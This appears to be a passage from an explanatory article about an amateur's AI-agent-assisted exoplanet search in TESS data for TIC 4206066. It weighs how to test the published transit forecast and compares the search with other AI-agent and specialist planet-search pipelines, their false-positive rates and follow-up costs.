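The run lasts 26 days, long enough for about eight transits at 3.18-day intervals, though one could fall during the break for sending data to Earth. A planet with an 11.13-day period would transit at least twice, with about a one in three chance of a third. Wright does not say whether the published forecast includes the weaker signal.

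In the earlier example of a 200 ppm dip with 500 ppm of scatter, eight transits give a signal-to-noise ratio (S/N) of 6.8. That is below NASA's cutoff of 7.1 for a blind search, where noise has more than a billion chances to produce a signal that looks like a planet. A forecast fixes the period and transit times in advance, so noise has only one chance. An S/N of 3 would then be good evidence, because Gaussian noise reaches it only about once in 740 tries.

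If the star dims on time, noise and instrument faults become very unlikely explanations. A background binary would also dim on schedule, so the result would not help to distinguish it from a planet. Suppose someone started with a 60% chance of a planet, a 30% chance of a binary and a 10% chance of a false alarm. A clear success would almost rule out a false alarm, leaving about a 67% chance of a planet and a 33% chance of a binary. These percentages are only an illustration, but the planet would remain twice as likely as the binary however strong the new dips were. Darth Sahara also notes that a match would not be final proof.

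**If the star does not dim** and the data are good, the earlier dips most likely came from noise or the instrument rather than a planet. In the example, eight transits would measure the average depth to within about 29 ppm, so a result near zero would be incompatible with a 200 ppm dip.

Real planets can stop transiting, but without other evidence this is a weak explanation for a missed forecast. 24 Канал's *Дослідники роками спостерігали за далекою планетою, а потім вона просто зникла* describes TOI-2535 b, a gas giant that astronomers saw crossing its star from April 2019 to March 2026, after which its transits stopped. Researchers think the gravity of an unseen neighbor, at least as massive as Saturn, tilted the orbit until the planet no longer passed in front of the star as seen from Earth. A similar tilt could explain a missed forecast at TIC 4206066 only if it moved the orbit out of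 view in the ten months after Sector 98 ended.

**An unclear result** is also possible. With the 100 ppm of red noise from the earlier example, the expected S/N of eight transits falls to about 4.3, and a real planet would score below 3 about 9% of the time. At GJ 774, for example, Tripp measured a depth of only 97 ± 106 ppm in one poor sector, Sector 101, while the other seven gave depths between 239 and 477 ppm. Anyone with only Sector 101 might have concluded that the signal was gone.

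The star might also dim every 3.18 days, but several hours before or after the forecast time. The agents could have made a timing error, but these dips would be weaker evidence for a planet than dips at the right time. If a searcher accepts a dip anywhere in the cycle, noise can produce a match in any of 38 two-hour slots instead of just one. So Rabtsevych would need to correct the forecast and test it on another set of observations.

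The 11.13-day signal will be harder to test. If its dips are also 200 ppm deep and last about three hours, and the noise is purely random, two transits would give an S/N of 4.2. A fault during either transit could create or hide the signal, so even a good match would need more data.

Wright mentions only predicted times in the forecast. If Rabtsevych did not also specify which light curve he would use, how he would flatten it and how deep the dips had to be, he could still adjust those choices after seeing the data. Publishing the choices before the release would reduce this risk. MIT gives nobody exclusive access to data from discretionary targets, so anyone can download the light curve and check the forecast, even if Rabtsevych doesn't keep his promise to report a miss.

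### The position in December 2026

TESS finished observing Sector 110 on November 26 and moved on to Sector 111, which MIT's *Observation Sector 111* schedules until December 22. MIT releases measurements of discretionary targets with the rest of their sector's data. NASA's *Observing dates* gives a two-month limit, so the Sector 110 data are due in the public archive by January 26, 2027.

As of December 5, 2026, neither Rabtsevych nor the TESS team appears to have announced whether the star dimmed at the predicted time. Since he has no early access to the measurements, his silence is not a sign that the prediction failed.

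## What comparable searches have found

The new TESS data can show whether one star dims at the predicted times, but other searches give a better idea of how often a project like Rabtsevych's finds a real planet. At least three other projects used general AI agents to look for planets in 2026, and teams of astronomers published much larger searches with purpose-built software.

### Searches with general AI agents

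OpenAI's *Searching for distant planets with Astra* (November 24, 2026) described searches by two amateurs. One of them, OpenAI engineer Kevin Bond, had Codex compare published methods of finding transits and combine them into one program. According to a Chinese report on the post, 凤凰网科技's *业余天文爱好者用AI“挖星* (2026), one agent in the program picked out suspicious dips and another examined them more closely. Codex also repeatedly revised its own code and tested whether the results improved. Bond ran the program on data from NASA's Kepler telescope for about 100,000 stars, and it flagged more than 200 signals.

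Ten of the signals came from known planets, which Bond took as a sign that the program worked. Whether ten is a good result depends on how many known planets were in his sample. He probably searched the many stars that Kepler recorded in addition to its original targets, which Vishal Gajjar of the SETI Institute commented on in the post. Astronomers probably know of few planets around those stars, so ten could be a good result. Lafarga and colleagues note that Kepler also monitored more than 110,000 stars for four years and found over 2,700 planets that astronomers have since confirmed or validated. If Bond searched mostly those stars, his program missed more than 99% of their known planets.

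Bond singled out two stars with possible new planets. KIC 5689121 is about half as wide as the Sun and dims every 13.8 days, possibly because of a planet 2.4 times as wide as Earth. Such a planet should cause dips about 1,900 ppm deep, more than five times the depth expected at TIC 4206066. KIC 6691030 dims every 4.8 days and may have a planet smaller than Neptune. *Two Amateur Astronomers Used OpenAI's Codex and Astra* (Faisal, 2026) reports that neither star is on Kepler's list of objects worth a closer look.

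The SETI Institute's check found the same two signals, but reports differ on how it was done. Faisal writes that Gajjar ran his own search, while 凤凰网科技 writes that an astronomer at the institute independently reran the search. If the check used different software, a bug in Bond's program would be an unlikely explanation for the signals. Rerunning Bond's program would be a much weaker test for a bug. Neither method would rule out a background binary as the source of the signals.

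The second amateur, Ethan Byrd, founded an email infrastructure startup. He tried several models, then used OpenAI's Astra to search data on about 19 million stars, mostly from TESS. Astra reviewed published methods, wrote the software and ran the first checks. One part of the search covered planets in general, and another focused on the habitable zone, where a planet could be warm enough for liquid water. The first pass found 49 candidates. Byrd submitted the strongest to the TESS team, was preparing to submit two more and promised a paper and a data release.

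Astronomers had not confirmed any of Bond's or Byrd's candidates by November 27, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's Codex, Astra Help Astronomers Spot Possible Exoplanets* (2026). OpenAI makes both tools and had good reason to pick searches that went well, so the two examples are poor evidence of how often such searches succeed.

A volunteer project called Wanderers published a pilot search of 1,998 stars near the part of the northern sky that TESS watches longest. It found no planets. The team ruled out all 23 strong repeating signals: 17 were pulsating stars, three were data artifacts, and the other three were a pair of eclipsing stars, a set of inconsistent dips, and light from a neighboring star. The team also ruled out all 301 single dips. Many of those occurred at the same moment in many stars, so the spacecraft must have caused them.

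Finding no new candidates among so few stars is not surprising. RAVEN, a specialist search, found about one new candidate for every 2,260 stars. At that rate, a search of 1,998 stars would find none about 40% of the time.

The number of false signals is more informative. At the pilot's rate, 126,000 stars would produce about 1,450 strong repeating signals that were not planets. Rabtsevych's rate may have been lower, because the pilot included many giant and pulsating stars, but his agents probably still had to reject hundreds.

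Wanderers also tested how well AI agents do this job. After fixing the scoring rules and sealing the answers, the team gave the agents 100 TESS signals whose true nature astronomers already knew. Three models, each working alone, judged 83% to 86% correctly, which was below the target the team had set in advance. The automated program LEO-Vetter scored 80%. When two models judged each signal and a stronger one settled disagreements, the score rose to 93%, but the team has yet to repeat this additional test on new signals. With only 100 signals, each score is uncertain by five to eight percentage points.

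The higher score gives some support to Rabtsevych's habit of checking one model's answers against others, though his procedure may have been quite different. But when planets are rare, even a fairly accurate agent can accept more false signals than planets. Suppose a search turns up 1,450 false signals and 50 planets, and an agent judges 85% of each group correctly. It would accept about 218 false signals and 42 planets, so about five of every six candidates would be false.

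### Specialist pipelines

*The T16 Planet Hunt* (Roth, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) searched 54.4 million stars from TESS's first year, including stars ten times fainter than the limit of MIT's Quick-Look Pipeline. The T16 project made its light curves by subtracting a reference image from each exposure so that only changes in brightness remained, a method that works well where stars are crowded together.

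After a search for repeating dips, a random forest sorted the signals into planets, eclipsing binaries and noise. A random forest classifies a signal by combining the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a random selection of the examples. The team trained this one on known signals and on artificial ones added to real light curves. In a test on signals left out of the training, it recognized 87% of the transits.

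Further automated checks removed signals that neighboring stars shared, that were centered on the wrong star, or that implied an object more than 2.5 times as wide as Jupiter. The team inspected the remaining signals, about 50,000, by eye. The final list has 11,554 candidates, of which 10,502 are new.

The team has followed up only one new candidate. Seven radial velocity measurements with a Magellan telescope in Chile confirmed that TIC 183374187 has a giant planet with about half of Jupiter's mass and a 5.06-day orbit. Roth and colleagues note that this one confirmation does not establish the list's false-positive rate. They warn that the list may contain more binaries than usual, because they had too many candidates to examine each one thoroughly.

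The search missed 766 of the 1,629 known candidates whose signals were strong enough to find, including 86 confirmed planets. The random forest had accepted 709 of the 766, but later checks removed them. A search like Rabtsevych's could lose planets in the same way if an agent added a strict check and nobody tested it on known planets.

T16 is also of little use for assessing small planets, because almost 98% of its candidates are the size of gas giants. Only 11 are between one and two times as wide as Earth, the range that includes the stronger candidate at TIC 4206066.

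RAVEN, the pipeline that Lafarga and colleagues used, covered 2.26 million brighter stars. It narrowed its signals to the 14,815 that looked like transits, then compared the planet explanation for each with seven alternatives, such as a background binary or a planet orbiting a neighboring star. For each alternative, two machine-learning models trained on simulations estimated the probability that the signal came from a planet rather than that alternative. RAVEN then adjusted the result for how common each kind of system is. A signal's final score is the lowest of its seven probabilities, so it scores high only if a planet is the more likely explanation in all seven comparisons.

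The search produced more than 2,000 candidates, about half of them new, and 118 newly validated planets. Of those planets, 31 were new detections and 87 were already known as candidates, so most came from better checking of old signals.

The team also tested RAVEN on 1,367 TESS candidates that astronomers had already classified, mostly using follow-up observations that RAVEN did not have. It classified 91% correctly. Of the candidates it rated at least 90% likely to be planets, more than 97% were planets.

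ExoMiner++, which NASA trained on Kepler and TESS data, only sorts signals that other software has already found. Some of the 7,000 candidates from its first run are probably on other lists too, so adding up the lists' totals would count them more than once.

### What to expect from 126,000 stars

Scaling each search's results to the size of Rabtsevych's search gives a rough estimate of how many new candidates he could have expected. The table also includes DIAmante, an earlier TESS search that Lafarga and colleagues describe.

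| Search | Stars | New candidates | Equivalent for 126,000 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAmante | 1.4 million | 842 | 76 |
| RAVEN | 2.26 million | About 1,000 | 56 |
| T16 | 54.4 million | 10,502 | 24 |
| Bond, with Codex | About 100,000 | 2 singled out | 2.5 |
| Rabtsevych | 126,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Byrd, with Astra | About 19 million | 49 | 0.3 |

The specialist pipelines found far more candidates per star than the amateurs did, partly because the searchers counted different things. Bond flagged more than 200 signals and singled out two, while T16 listed everything that passed a quick inspection. Rabtsevych may also have set aside weaker signals to concentrate on one star. Even allowing for such differences, Byrd's list is short, with about one candidate for every 75 that T16's rate would give. He may have used very strict checks, or his search may have missed most of the planets it could have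 found.

Many candidates on the longer lists are not planets. The team behind DTARPS, another search that Lafarga and colleagues describe, estimated that about half of its 772 candidates were false positives, even after vetting. About half of the 772 were in a range of sizes and periods where planets are rare, so the false-positive rate for small planets may be different.

RAVEN's 31 newly detected and validated planets are a better basis for judging Rabtsevych's result. At the same rate, 126,000 stars would yield one or two, so finding one real, unlisted planet would not be surprising. His chances could have been lower because earlier searches had already found the planets that were easier to detect, or higher because Sector 98 was twice as long as usual.

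RAVEN may already have searched TIC 4206066. It covered well-measured stars brighter than magnitude 14, and TIC 4206066, an orange dwarf 116 light-years away, should be at least ten times brighter than that limit. It used data from 2018 to 2022, which includes both earlier years in which Rabtsevych found dips. The team published a table of all 14,815 transit-like signals, so anyone can check whether it includes the 3.18-day signal. If it does, Rabtsevych was not the first to detect the signal, but he would have independent support for it. If it doesn't, the signal may have been too weak to detect before TESS recorded Sector 98.

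### How well the searches are documented

| Search | Test on known signals | Public material | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabtsevych | None reported | Predicted transit times | None reported |
| Bond | Found 10 known planets; total in sample not reported | None reported | SETI Institute found both signals again |
| Byrd | None reported | Paper and data promised | One candidate submitted to the TESS team |
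| Wanderers | Single agents judged 83–86% of 100 signals correctly | Agent tools and reasons for rejecting signals | No candidates to check |
| T16 | Missed 766 of 1,629 known candidates | Light curves, candidate list and vetting plots | Peer review |
| RAVEN | Classified 91% of 1,367 known candidates correctly | Code and candidate tables | Compared with other teams' classifications |

ExoMiner++ is not in the table because it does not run searches. Its code is public, and its developers described the model in the *Astronomical Journal*.

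T16 covered more than 400 times as many stars as Rabtsevych, but its false-positive rate is also unknown. Roth and colleagues did not test the search with artificial transits either, because repeating it several times would have taken much longer than the original six months. Rabtsevych could run such a test much more easily, with only 126,000 stars to search.

T16 differs from Rabtsevych's search mainly in that readers can examine its candidates, because the team published a page of plots for each one, including its light curve and an image showing where the dimming occurred. With a similar page for TIC 4206066, readers could answer many of the open questions about its dips. Rabtsevych did publish a forecast before TESS collected the new data. The reports on Bond and Byrd contain no mention of either doing this.

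### More candidates than telescopes can check

Amateurs found planet candidates in TESS data before coding agents were available. Volunteers in Planet Hunters TESS inspected light curves and found 90 new candidates, as Lafarga and colleagues note, but professional astronomers had designed the project. Rabtsevych ran his own search and tests in about two weeks, and his report was good enough to get two-minute observations from TESS.

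Agents probably saved Rabtsevych more programming time than computing time. T16 processed nearly 84 million light curves in six months, or about 126,000 every seven hours, although those light curves had far fewer points than those from Sector 98. Without an agent, someone with no background in astronomy would have to find the right software, learn the data formats and make everything work together, which could easily take months. But Rabtsevych was used to handling data, and Bond and Byrd work in technology, so their experience may not apply to everyone.

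Confirming the candidates is harder to speed up. Hardegree-Ullman gave Wright three reasons: "there are just so many candidates," astronomers compete for a limited number of telescopes, and some stars are too faint for useful follow-up. Rabtsevych told Wright that many people had started searching TESS data since his post, which could add to the number of candidates.

The T16 results support Hardegree-Ullman's point. That search alone increased the number of TESS candidates by a factor of 2.4. Its brighter candidates include 2,479 that are not on the mission's official list. But earlier pipelines had already flagged most of the bright signals and recorded no reason to reject most of the unlisted ones, so another detection around these stars would add little.

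Roth and colleagues also estimate how much telescope time follow-up would take. For a Jupiter-mass planet in a ten-day orbit around a Sun-like star of magnitude 16, one useful velocity measurement takes about 0.8 hours. For a planet of ten Earth masses, it would take about 820 hours. Ruling out binaries needs much less precision, and the exposures for all 11,143 candidates with repeated transits would total only about 11 hours. Moving the telescope between stars would take much longer. At five minutes per visit, two visits to each star would take 1,860 hours, or more than 230 eight-hour nights.

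TIC 4206066 is a better target than most of these stars because it is bright. But Roth and colleagues note that it is hard to get errors below about 1 meter per second, even with modern spectrographs, and a rocky planet there is expected to move the star at only 1.5 meters per second. If N measurements each have an error σ, the error in the size of the star's motion is roughly σ × √(2/N). To measure 1.5 meters per second to within 20%, astronomers would need at least 22 measurements with one of the best instruments, and more if the star is active.

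Agents could also shorten the queue of candidates awaiting follow-up. By December 4, Wanderers had chosen second opinions on existing TESS candidates as its first big job. At least two contributors judge each candidate independently, and some of the signals they receive are hidden tests with known answers. The project rules out a candidate, or sends it on as a likely planet, only if agents from at least two AI companies agree. In its trials, one opinion took an agent one to three minutes, so two opinions on each of 7,000 candidates would take roughly 230 to 700 hours of agent time. Astronomers could then spend less telescope time on binaries, though any planets the agents wrongly rejected might wait much longer for follow-up.
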